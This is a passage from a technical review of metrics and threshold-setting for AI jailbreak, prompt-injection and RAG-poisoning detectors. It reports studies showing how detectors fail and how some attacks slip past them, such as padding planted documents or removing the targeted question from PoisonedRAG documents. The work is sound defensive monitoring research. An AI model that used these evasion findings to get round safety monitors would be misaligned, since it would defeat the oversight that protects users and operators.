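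Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made an influential case for this curve when positives are rare. They simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8, but one ranked many more positives near the top. The precision-recall plot clearly separated the two. It also showed the effect of adding negatives, while the ROC plot stayed the same. When the number of negatives rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the classifier with the weaker top scores went from 160 false alarms to 1,600 at 50% recall, and its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%.

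They found similar disagreements in real data when they tested five programs that search for microRNA genes. On a set with 111 genes among 13,555 candidates, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106.

Richardson and colleagues accept the simulation results but argue that the classifier ranked items equally well on both sets, and that its precision fell only because there were more negatives to flag by mistake. This makes AUPRC hard to compare between data sets with different proportions of positives. They tried subtracting the random baseline, dividing by it, and rescaling, but none of these removed the effect of prevalence, because the size of that effect depends on the classifier.

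AUPRC reflects the burden of false alarms only if the test set has about the same class imbalance as the traffic. X scores 0.954 on a balanced benchmark.

Easy negatives inflate AUROC. When Richardson and colleagues added negatives that scored below all the positives, AUROC rose and AUPRC stayed the same. If an evaluator adds nine easy harmless prompts for each one already in X's test set, X's AUROC rises from 0.990 to 0.999 and its recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% rises from zero to 100%, although its scores on the original prompts are unchanged.

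### The dispute over rare classes

Many researchers believe AUPRC is a better measure than AUROC whenever positives are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls AUROC deceptive under severe imbalance, and *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the same view. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC because even a small false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when negatives greatly outnumber positives.

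McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general claim. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

Their main argument is mathematical. Take each harmful item's score as a threshold t, and let F(t) be the false-alarm rate and Q(t) the share of all items flagged at that threshold. Then

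AUROC = 1 − average of F(t),

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F(t)/Q(t),

where both averages run over the harmful items. AUROC gives every false alarm the same weight. AUPRC divides by the flag rate, so false alarms among the highest scores count for much more.

Suppose a harmless item scores just above a harmful one, and a change to the detector swaps them. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking. Average precision rises about 5,000 times as much for a swap between ranks 1 and 2 as for a swap between ranks 1,000 and 1,001 that involves the hundredth harmful item.

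The better weighting depends on how serious misses and false alarms are, not on how rare the positives are. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when the seriousness of each error is unknown or when misses are serious, because the harmful items a detector would otherwise miss have low scores. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are much worse than misses, as when a laboratory can test only the most promising molecules. A team that reviews only the highest-scoring conversations is in a similar position.

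They also prove that AUPRC can favor one group over another. If positives are rare enough in one group and that group's scores are well calibrated, the correction that raises AUPRC the most will almost always be in the other group. In a simulation with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, selecting changes by AUPRC improved the ranking in the 5% group and, in one version, made it worse in the 1% group. On four real data sets, the effect was clearer where prevalence differed more between groups, and results were mixed where prevalence was similar. Tuning a detector for AUPRC could similarly improve its performance on the harms most common in its test set but not on rarer ones.

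Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", since it measures only ranking. But they add that no AUROC value is high enough to prove a model useful, and they recommend reporting it with calibration and a cost-based measure such as net benefit.

AUROC is a sensible choice for a researcher comparing different ways to train a detector before knowing its traffic, error costs or threshold. But as critics point out, a detector with a high AUROC can still have very low precision. AUPRC shows this if the test set has a realistic proportion of harmful examples, but it also averages over many thresholds that nobody will use. Once a developer knows roughly which false-alarm rates are acceptable, it makes more sense to compare detectors only at those rates.

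### Partial AUROC and recall at a fixed rate

Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-alarm rate, m. The raw area can't exceed m, so software usually rescales it with a formula known as the McClish correction:

scaled partial AUROC = ½ × [1 + (area − m²/2) / (m − m²/2)].

Random scores then give 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1, as with the full AUROC. Richardson and colleagues recommend partial AUROC when only the highest scores matter, because it separates classifiers like those of Saito and Rehmsmeier and doesn't change with prevalence. They use m = 10%, as is customary in their field, antibody research. That limit is too loose for a detector on live traffic, where it would allow 99,900 false alarms per million items. X scores 0.947 with m = 10% and 0.497 with m = 1%.

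Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is a single point on the curve, which makes it simpler to explain. An evaluator sets the threshold so that only, say, 1% of harmless items score above it, then measures the share of attacks that score above it. Every detector raises the same number of false alarms at that rate, so the one with the highest recall has the lowest total cost, whatever the relative cost of a miss and a false alarm.

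However, the best detector can change with the false-alarm rate. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combined a guard model with perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, two measures of how unusual a text is. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the model's internal representation of the text is from those of ordinary texts.

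| Method | Recall at 0.5% false alarms | Recall at 1% | Recall at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| With perplexity | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| With both | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

A different combination has the highest recall in each column. A benchmark that reports recall at only one false-alarm rate therefore may not identify the best detector for a company that needs a different rate.

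Van Calster and colleagues object to any fixed limit on one kind of error, because the right limit depends on prevalence and on how many positives the model catches at that limit. A company with a firm limit on refusals or review time can reasonably ignore this objection, but without one, the false-alarm limit has to come from an estimate of error costs.

Many detectors perform poorly at low false-alarm rates. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared its method with earlier ones on models that accept images and text. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, most of the earlier detectors had very low recall, often close to zero, because they gave many jailbreaks and harmless inputs similar scores.

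### Plots with stretched axes

The low false-alarm rates that matter most take up very little room on a ROC plot, where the range from 0.1% to 1% occupies less than a hundredth of the width. *The DET curve in assessment of detection task performance* (Martin, Doddington and colleagues, 1997) introduced the detection error trade-off (DET) curve, with examples from speaker and language recognition. It plots the miss rate against the false-alarm rate, so a lower curve is better. It places each rate at its probit, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, which stretches both axes near zero. On a DET axis that runs from 0.1% to 50%, the same range of 0.1% to 1% occupies a quarter of the width.

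The DET curve is a straight line if the scores of harmful and harmless items follow bell curves with the same spread. *Joint PLDA for Simultaneous Modeling of Two Factors* (2018) considers this a reasonable approximation for many speaker-verification systems. On that assumption, one operating point determines the whole line, so we can estimate how detectors A and B would perform at each other's false-alarm rates.

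| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% | 73% | 80% |
| Recall at a false-alarm rate of 2% | 95% | 97% |
| Equal error rate | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| AUROC | 0.9955 | 0.9973 |

B would be the better detector at both false-alarm rates, and A's higher recall so far would come entirely from its looser threshold. If B's developer lowered its threshold until B raised as many false alarms as A, B's total cost on live traffic at c = 200 would be about 26,000, compared with 29,980 for A. The AUROCs differ by only 0.002, but recall at a 0.1% false-alarm rate differs by seven percentage points.

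The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are the same. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013) defends it as a summary of the whole curve, because it sets an upper limit on the overall error rate at the best threshold, whatever the prevalence. But harm detectors rarely operate at that threshold, and the equal error rate is a poor guide to recall at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

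### Twelve attack families at two false-alarm budgets

Jailbreak detectors can depart very far from the bell-curve pattern. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals:

- MTK compares the model's representation of a prompt, layer by layer, with its representations of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious.
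- GradSafe compares gradients, the adjustments that training on a prompt would make to the model, with those for safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect analyzes the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes as it reads a prompt.
- The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's representations of MTK's reference prompts.

Tehabsim and colleagues used a perplexity filter as a baseline. They used four language models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B) and attacks from twelve families: SAA, nanoGCG, Zulu, AutoDAN, DrAttack, IJP, PAIR, TAP, JailJudge and three variants of PAP. They set thresholds for false-alarm budgets of 5% and 1% on prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, and measured false alarms on 500 other ToxicChat prompts.

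The table gives the range of results over the four language models. Each result is itself an average over the twelve families.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 5% budget | Recall at 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.912–0.962 | 55.4–74.2% | 12.5–36.9% |
| GradSafe | 0.786–0.947 | 35.0–69.7% | 17.8–22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591–0.930 | 8.5–52.9% | 0.8–26.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.881–0.950 | 40.3–70.5% | 18.8–41.6% |
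| Perplexity | 0.521–0.595 | 12.1–25.2% | 8.5–17.1% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best internal detector was the linear probe on Llama-3, which caught 41.6% of attacks on average and had an AUROC of 0.938. MTK had the highest AUROC of all, 0.962, on the same model but caught only 17.4%. On Llama-2, perplexity caught more attacks than MTK (17.1% against 12.5%) despite a much lower AUROC (0.574 against 0.935). Perplexity does well on a few attack families and poorly on the rest. It caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models.

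The averages hide even larger gaps for single families. These are some of MTK's results at the 5% budget:

| Attack family and model | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SAA, Mistral | 0.981 | 100% |
| AutoDAN, Llama-2 | 0.969 | 93.6% |
| SAA, Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| DrAttack, Mistral | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| JailJudge, Mistral | 0.918 | 55.0% |
| SAA, Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Zulu, Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |

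Two rows have the same AUROC, 0.918, but recalls of 55.0% and 0.2%. If SAA's scores on Llama-3 had followed the bell-curve pattern, recall would have been about 55% at the measured false-alarm rate of 3.2%. MTK actually caught one prompt in 500, or 0.2%.

McDermott and colleagues' formula for AUROC helps explain the SAA results. An AUROC of 0.942 on Llama-2 means that, on average, 5.8% of harmless prompts score above an SAA prompt. The SAA scores lie close together, so the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget falls just above most of them. As the false-alarm rate goes from 5.4% to 7.6%, recall rises from 11.4% to 100%. Detector X has the same kind of jump in recall, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of around 6%.

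The released SAA prompts all contain the same request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a set of 850 different requests in the same form. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Removing the text that the attack appends to each request raised recall to 93.5% and 96.9%.

Other failures came from poor ranking. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.090, so it scored most of these attacks below most harmless prompts, and changing the threshold would help little. But in 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a language model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher and a recall below 20% at the 5% false-alarm budget. With SAA excluded, nine pairings still had such a family.

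The percentages may not apply to the detectors that companies use. The study used small open language models from 2023 and 2024 and included no guard models. The evaluators adapted GradSafe for three of the four models and HiddenDetect for all four, and Tehabsim and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the detectors. The attacks were published prompts that nobody had adapted to evade these detectors, so a determined attacker could evade them more often. Recall counts every attack prompt, whether or not it would have worked. In a manual check of 40 answers that an automatic judge had labeled harmful, only 3 met a stricter test of actionable harm.

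### Thresholds that don't carry over

Tehabsim and colleagues also set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's false-alarm rate on Llama-2 stayed close to 5%. On real prompts from ToxicChat, the rate was 23.6% for Llama-2, 11.6% for Llama-3, 27.2% for Mistral and 25.2% for Vicuna. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

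Dolly prompts get lower scores than real user prompts. A threshold that only 5% of Dolly prompts exceed is therefore too low for real traffic. MTK and the linear probe may have this problem partly because their reference data also include Dolly prompts, which makes other Dolly prompts look especially harmless. But GradSafe and the perplexity filter had the same problem.

The small number of calibration prompts doesn't explain the gap. By chance alone, a threshold set on 200 prompts could produce a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, but most of the observed rates were higher. MTK also raised fewer false alarms when the evaluators set its threshold on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

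Resetting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought false alarms back to about 5%, but recall usually fell.

| Detector and model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama-2 | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 11.6% | 93.3% | 74.2% |
| Linear probe, Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
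| GradSafe, Mistral | 30.4% | 75.4% | 35.0% |
| HiddenDetect, Mistral | 2.6% | 3.7% | 9.4% |

MTK's recall of 96.5% on Llama-2 is higher than detector A's, but MTK would also raise about 236,000 false alarms per million items on the example's live traffic. An evaluation that measured false alarms on Dolly prompts and recall on attacks would report rates of about 5% and 96.5%, but MTK did not achieve that combination on real traffic. HiddenDetect on Mistral is the exception in the table, because its Dolly threshold was too strict for ToxicChat and resetting it raised recall.

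### Effects of the reference prompts

MTK's results also depend on which reference prompts its developer chooses. Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and drew new sets of reference prompts at random. On Mistral, recall on SAA at the 5% budget ranged from 0% to 100%, while the average AUROC over all families changed relatively little.

They then replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts in the style of SAA and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Vicuna, SAA recall rose from 1.1% to 100%, while the average for the others fell from 56.3% to 49.2%. On Mistral, both fell, SAA recall from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Replacing the same 200 prompts with ordinary malicious ones had almost no effect on Llama-3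 or Vicuna, so the style of the new prompts caused the changes on those two models.

The released version of MTK uses one random draw for each language model. Among 50 draws, the released one had the second-highest average AUROC for Llama-2 and the highest for each of the other three models. Tehabsim and colleagues reach no conclusion about how the developers chose it, but recommend reporting results over several draws.

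## Setting the threshold and measuring rare errors

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is one error in 1,000 harmless items, so a test set of a few hundred prompts may produce no false alarms. A developer who wants a rate that low has to set the threshold using a handful of extreme scores in the calibration set, and a few wrong labels among them can distort the result.

### Rules for choosing a threshold

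| Rule | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | A cost ratio, the live prevalence, and either calibrated scores or labeled test items |
| Highest recall under a false-alarm cap | A cap and a sample of harmless items |
| Highest F1 under a false-alarm cap | A cap and a labeled sample of harmful and harmless items |

With calibrated scores, the lowest-cost threshold is 1/(1 + c), where c is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. If false alarms are capped, the lowest threshold that meets the cap gives the highest recall, because lowering the threshold never reduces recall.

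A low cap on the false-alarm rate can still leave many flags wrong. On the example's live traffic, even a detector that caught every harmful item would have a precision of only 50% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

### False-alarm rates under a 0.1% cap

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in a model's input to override those of the application). The detector compares the model's internal representation of an input with those of about 65,000 labeled examples. Its score is the share of malicious examples among the nearest neighbors, averaged over several layers of the model. For each of three small open models, Azov and colleagues chose settings and a threshold separately for text and images, taking those that gave the fewest misses on validation data with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%.

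| Model and input | False alarms on test data | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, text | 3 of 600 | 0.5% | 65.7% |
| Phi-3.5, images | 49 of 460 | 10.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-3, text | 36 of 600 | 6.0% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-3, images | 0 of 460 | 0% | 70.7% |
| SmolVLM2, text | 1 of 600 | 0.2% | 39.9% |
| SmolVLM2, images | 0 of 460 | 0% | 28.2% |

All six settings met the cap on validation data, but two reached at least 60 times the cap on test data. For text, the likely reason is that about 98% of the harmless validation prompts were exam questions, while the test prompts came from general instructions, reading-comprehension questions and hotel reviews. Gemma-3's false-alarm rate was 11% on the instructions, 7% on the comprehension questions and zero on the hotel reviews.

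The image validation set had only 1,000 harmless items, so the cap allowed one false alarm. Azov and colleagues tried 175 combinations of settings for each model and input type. With so many combinations and so few false alarms allowed, some would probably have met the cap by luck. A simpler version for Phi-3.5 kept settings that had worked on two models and tuned only the threshold. It raised no false alarms on the same 460 images and still caught 97.5% of the attacks.

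Azov and colleagues applied the same cap to their own reproductions of earlier detectors and got worse results. One, PIShield, flagged essentially every harmless test prompt. They had trained its classifier on the validation data they also used to set its threshold, so meeting the cap on that data was no evidence that PIShield would meet it on other data.

### False-alarm rates under a 1% cap

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, evaluated a prompt-injection and jailbreak detector called Gate on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. They used cross-validation, so each prompt's score came from a model that had not trained on it. They chose a single threshold for all the benchmarks that gave the highest F1 with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. They describe 1% as roughly the rate above which users report alert fatigue.

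| Threshold | F1 | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 under the cap | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Highest F1 without a cap | 98.7% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 4.2% |

The recall, precision and false-alarm rate imply that about 73% of the samples were attacks. On that mix, removing the cap catches about three more attacks for each additional false alarm, so F1 rises. On the example's live traffic, the same change would catch 35 more attacks per million items but add about 32,000 false alarms. It would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 900 times as bad as a false alarm. The cap therefore matters much more than F1 here. F1 was still rising when the false-alarm rate reached the 1% cap, so maximizing recall under the same cap would have led to nearly the same threshold.

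The search for the threshold used the same predictions that the table summarizes, so the 1.0% is not an independent test result. A pooled rate can also meet a cap while individual sources exceed it. At this threshold, the detector flagged 2.7% of the 339 prompts in NotInject, a harmless set that tests for overblocking, and 1.4% of 971 harmless prompts from WildGuard.

F1 also does little to determine the threshold. Without a cap, the five rounds of cross-validation chose thresholds from 0.20 to 0.65, although F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. Goehausen and Sousa call this tight clustering, but only the F1 scores are close together. Thresholds as far apart as 0.20 and 0.65 could have quite different false-alarm rates.

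### Separate thresholds for each kind of harm

A detector that gives separate scores for weapons, cybercrime and insults can have a threshold for each. If costs determine the thresholds, a category with c = 1,000 has a threshold of 0.1%, and one with c = 1 has a threshold of 50%.

Caps for separate categories add up, because a flag in any category stops an item. Ten categories capped at 0.1% each could together flag up to 1% of harmless traffic. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, measured this effect in RAGuard, a filter for documents that attackers planted in a search collection. RAGuard flags a document if any of three measurements is extreme, which gives it four ways to flag a harmless document, each at a rate of 2.5%. The combined rate could be at most 10%, and Kumar and Sahaym measured 9.8%.

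A developer who allows a fixed number of false alarms must divide them among the categories. Total harm from misses is lowest when one more false alarm would prevent the same amount of harm in every category. If an extra false alarm prevents more harm in the weapons category than in the insult category, the weapons threshold should be lower and the insult threshold higher. Setting these thresholds requires harmful examples from every category, and the rarest categories may have too few to estimate recall.

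### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that keeps the error rate under a cap on calibration data can let it exceed the cap later by chance, even if the traffic stays the same. Neyman-Pearson classification limits this risk by leaving a margin below the cap. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes one such method, the umbrella algorithm of Tong and colleagues, which sets the threshold at one of the ranked scores in a held-out sample of one class.

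Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest of n harmless scores. The true false-alarm rate is above the cap α only if none of the n items came from the top α of the score distribution, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping this probability at or below 5% takes 299 harmless items for a cap of 1% and 2,995 for a cap of 0.1%. With more items, the threshold can be lower. For a 0.1% cap and 10,000 items, it can be the fifth-highest score, which leaves four items above it, whereas a developer who applied the cap only to the sample's false-alarm rate would allow ten.

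Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee but needs fewer items. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to phishing emails. For a new item x, they count how many of n harmless calibration items score at least as high and calculate

p(x) = (1 + count) / (n + 1).

The detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α. A harmless item is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 items, so the chance of flagging it is at most α. This works with as few as 99 calibration items for a 1% cap and 999 for a 0.1% cap. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so the true false-alarm rate for one set can exceed α. The Neyman-Pearson method limits the chance of that happening.

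Bista and colleagues calibrated three models on 2,000 legitimate emails with a cap of 1%. They compared the results with ordinary thresholds chosen on validation data.

| Model | Distinct scores | False-alarm rate, ordinary | Recall, ordinary | False-alarm rate, conformal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
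| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The two chatbots gave only 10 or 11 different scores, so many emails tied and few thresholds were possible. For GPT-4o, the lowest threshold that met the cap gave 56% recall on malicious emails at a false-alarm rate of just 0.1%. Averaging three runs with some randomness produced 105 different scores and raised recall to 73.2% at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

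Chance probably does not explain the 4.0% false-alarm rate for Claude Sonnet 4. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so a true rate of 4% would have produced about 68 false alarms, and the cap allowed only 17. Either the two sets of emails differed, or the ordinary method handled tied scores badly. The comparison therefore may not show how much a conformal threshold improves on a carefully chosen ordinary one.

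Conformal risk control extends the guarantee to the expected miss rate. A related method, Learn-then-Test, checks a set of candidate thresholds and accepts those that, with high confidence, have an error rate below the limit. It corrects for having tested many candidates, as *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies risk control to a general-purpose language model that answers only yes or no, which has no threshold to adjust. The method instead searches for a system prompt that passes as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the missed-attack rate below a certified limit.

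All these guarantees assume that the calibration and future items are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. They also require the developer to finish the detector before calibrating it. Bista and colleagues would collect a new calibration set after any update. If the harmless traffic changes, the limit on the conformal false-alarm rate rises from α to α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. An ε of just 1% could thus raise a limit of 0.1% to 1.1%.

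Exchangeability is more plausible for harmless items than for attacks, because harmless users don't try to evade the detector. A certified miss rate applies to attacks like those in the calibration set, and a new jailbreak method may be nothing like them. Even for harmless items, Tehabsim and colleagues' thresholds did not transfer from curated prompts to real ones.

### Correcting scores for prevalence

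Thresholds based on expected cost need scores corrected for live prevalence. Elkan's correction is simplest in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

live odds = score odds × live prevalence odds / training prevalence odds.

A score of 0.9 on balanced data means odds of 9 to 1. At a live prevalence of 0.1%, those odds fall to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

The same formula converts a threshold. With c = 200, live odds of 1/200 correspond to odds of 999/200 on the balanced scale, or a score of about 0.83.

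| Live prevalence | Probability of harm at a balanced score of 0.9 | Balanced-scale threshold for c = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.005 |
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.33 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.83 |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.98 |

At very low prevalence, the threshold falls near 1, where small errors in the scores matter most. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99 correspond to odds of 49 and 99, so an error of 0.01 there changes the probability of harm by a factor of two. The correction also depends on the estimate of live prevalence, and a tenfold error in that estimate produces a tenfold error in the odds. A false-alarm cap avoids both problems because it uses only the ranking of the scores, but the ranking can't show whether the cap is too strict or too loose.

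### Sending an item to a reviewer

So far, the detector either passes an item or blocks it. It can also send the item to a reviewer, which costs something every time but may prevent an error. Let a wrongful block cost 1, a miss cost c and a review cost r. For an item with probability p of being harmful, the expected costs are

- pc for passing it,
- 1 − p for blocking it, and
- r for sending it to a reviewer who never makes a mistake.

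Review has the lowest expected cost when p is between r/c and 1 − r. If review costs as much as a wrongful block, it is never the lowest-cost option.

Suppose that a miss costs $1,000 on average, a wrongful refusal costs $2 and a five-minute review costs $2.50. Refusing a doubtful request is then cheaper than having someone review it. If the penalty is instead account closure, and a wrongful closure costs $100, then c is 10 and r is 0.025. Review is cheapest for accounts with a probability of misuse between 0.25% and 97.5%. Without reviewers, the company would close every account whose probability of misuse exceeds 9.1%.

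Real reviewers make mistakes. If they miss a share m of harmful items and wrongly block a share f of harmless ones, the expected cost of review is

r + pmc + (1 − p)f.

Comparing this with the costs of passing and blocking gives a narrower range:

(r + f) / (c(1 − m) + f) < p < (1 − r − f) / (1 − f + mc).

| Reviewer, with r = 0.025 | Range for review, c = 10 | Range for review, c = 200 |
|---|---|---|
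| No mistakes | 0.25% to 97.5% | 0.01% to 97.5% |
| Misses 10% of harmful items and blocks 5% of harmless ones | 0.83% to 47% | 0.04% to 4.4% |

The reviewer's misses matter most when c is high. At c = 200, a reviewer who misses one harmful item in ten is worth consulting only when the probability of harm is below 4.4%. Above that, blocking the item immediately has a lower expected loss.

A team with limited time should start with the items for which review reduces expected loss the most. With an accurate reviewer, these are the items closest to the ordinary threshold of 1/(1 + c), where passing and blocking have equal expected loss. Items with the highest scores are less useful to review, since the detector can block them with little risk of error.

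The reviewer can also be another detector, such as the guard model in Cunningham and colleagues' system. The same formulas apply, with r as the cost of the extra computation. Bista and colleagues propose four responses based on p(x), the conformal value, which is lower for more suspicious items. Their system clears emails with p(x) above 0.10, sends those between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst and those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist, and blocks the rest. If the assumptions hold, people or filters intervene on at most 10% of legitimate emails, and the system blocks at most 0.5% of them.

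### A cost-based threshold that failed

Kumar and Sahaym include review in their cost formula. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to a language model to answer a question. An attacker who plants a document in the collection can influence the answer, so a filter scores each retrieved document before the model reads it. The total cost to minimize is

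(cost of a miss × misses) + (cost of a false block × false blocks) + (cost of a review × reviews).

The study simulated the review process, however, and none of its main results use it. The study therefore tests thresholds for passing and blocking but provides no evidence on how well review works.

Kumar and Sahaym compared ten filters on collections of general, medical, financial and legal documents, with 21,000 to 33,530 documents in each. They used four kinds of attack and tested each combination on 40 questions, with ten retrieved documents per question. They chose cost ratios from 1 to 20 for illustration.

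The paper's clearest example of a bad threshold is its own learned filter, which made no errors on the original medical attacks. The planted documents were then padded with shuffled words to match the length of ordinary ones.

| Padded medical attacks | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.953 |
| Misses at the filter's own threshold | 98.6% |
| Misses with the threshold reset to a 5% false-alarm rate | 32.1% |

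The filter still ranked most planted documents above most ordinary ones, but nearly all the planted documents' scores had fallen below the threshold. The filter had learned to treat short documents as suspicious. A version retrained without the length feature missed only 2.6% of the same attacks. A different type of classifier with all the original features missed none, so the failure was partly due to this model.

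PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack, begins each planted document with the exact question it targets. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question, RAGuard's misses rose from 19.1% to 76.3%, and its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. Resetting the threshold would not help RAGuard much, because its ranking had also become worse. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it missed 79.6%.

The filters' actual false-alarm rates also differed from their targets. A perplexity filter and a filter called DRS each had a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary documents, but across the four collections, the perplexity filter flagged 0.3% and DRS flagged 10.3%. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations and found that 12 did not report a false-alarm rate at the threshold in use.

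Prevalence also varied. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their filter on data in which 34.3% of the retrieved documents were planted, then used it where the share ranged from 9.0% to 74.6%. By the odds formula, a score of 0.5 would mean a 16% chance of an attack at 9.0% prevalence and an 85% chance at 74.6%.

Setting the threshold by error costs often made no difference. In 12 of 26 test conditions, it led to the same decisions as a threshold of 0.5. Five of those 12 had a cost ratio of 1, which makes the two thresholds identical. In the other seven, the decisions matched because nearly all scores were close to 0 or 1. Where scores were more spread out, the cost-based threshold reduced total cost by 38% in one legal test and 44% in one medical test.

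### How many harmless items a test needs

With 200 calibration prompts and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the conformal rule flags new items that score above the second-highest calibration score. Kumar and Sahaym note that the 99th percentile of their samples, which had at most 200 documents, was likewise the second-largest value. One unusual prompt can therefore move the threshold a long way. Its true false-alarm rate averages about 1%, but has a 5% chance of being above 2.3% and a 5% chance of being below 0.2%.

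Testing the threshold requires a separate set of harmless items. If a detector raises no false alarms on n of these items, then with 95% confidence its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 harmless items with no false alarms. With one false alarm, it requires about 4,700 items, and with two, about 6,300.

A good detector can easily fail such a test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the chance of no false alarms in 3,000 items is 22%. To give that detector about an 80% chance of passing, the test would need about 19,500 items and an allowance of up to 12 false alarms.

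Misses are harder to measure on live traffic, because most items the detector passes are harmless. Detector A passes about 979,000 items per million, of which 50 are harmful. If reviewers read 3,000 of these at random, they would probably find no misses. They could then conclude, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.1% of passed items are harmful. But 0.1% of 979,000 is 979 misses, and with 950 catches, recall could be as low as 49%.

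Reviewers learn more if they read a larger share of the items that score just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and weight each item to correct for the uneven sampling. They still need some items with very low scores, because an attack that completely evades the detector will score that low. Without this sampling, recall has to be estimated from collections of known attacks, which may not resemble real attacks. Detecting 59 out of 59 attacks in such a collection is enough to show with 95% confidence that recall on attacks of that kind is above 95%.

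### Intervals for rare errors

Every published error rate should have an interval, and the right method depends on how the evaluator obtained the rate.

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| One error rate on independent items | Clopper-Pearson or Wilson interval |
| F1, total cost or recall at a fixed false-alarm rate | Bootstrap: recalculate the result on many random resamples of the test set |
| Several versions of the same prompt or question | Bootstrap that resamples whole groups |
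| Two detectors on the same items | McNemar's test, or a bootstrap of the difference |

The usual confidence interval, the rate plus or minus two standard errors, fails for rare errors. If there are no false alarms, the interval has zero width. The ordinary bootstrap has the same flaw, since resampling a set without errors never produces one. Clopper-Pearson intervals come directly from the binomial distribution and give a positive upper limit even when no errors are observed. For the 460 images on which SALLIE raised no false alarms with Gemma-3, Azov and colleagues report an upper limit of 0.8% on the false-alarm rate, eight times the cap they had set.

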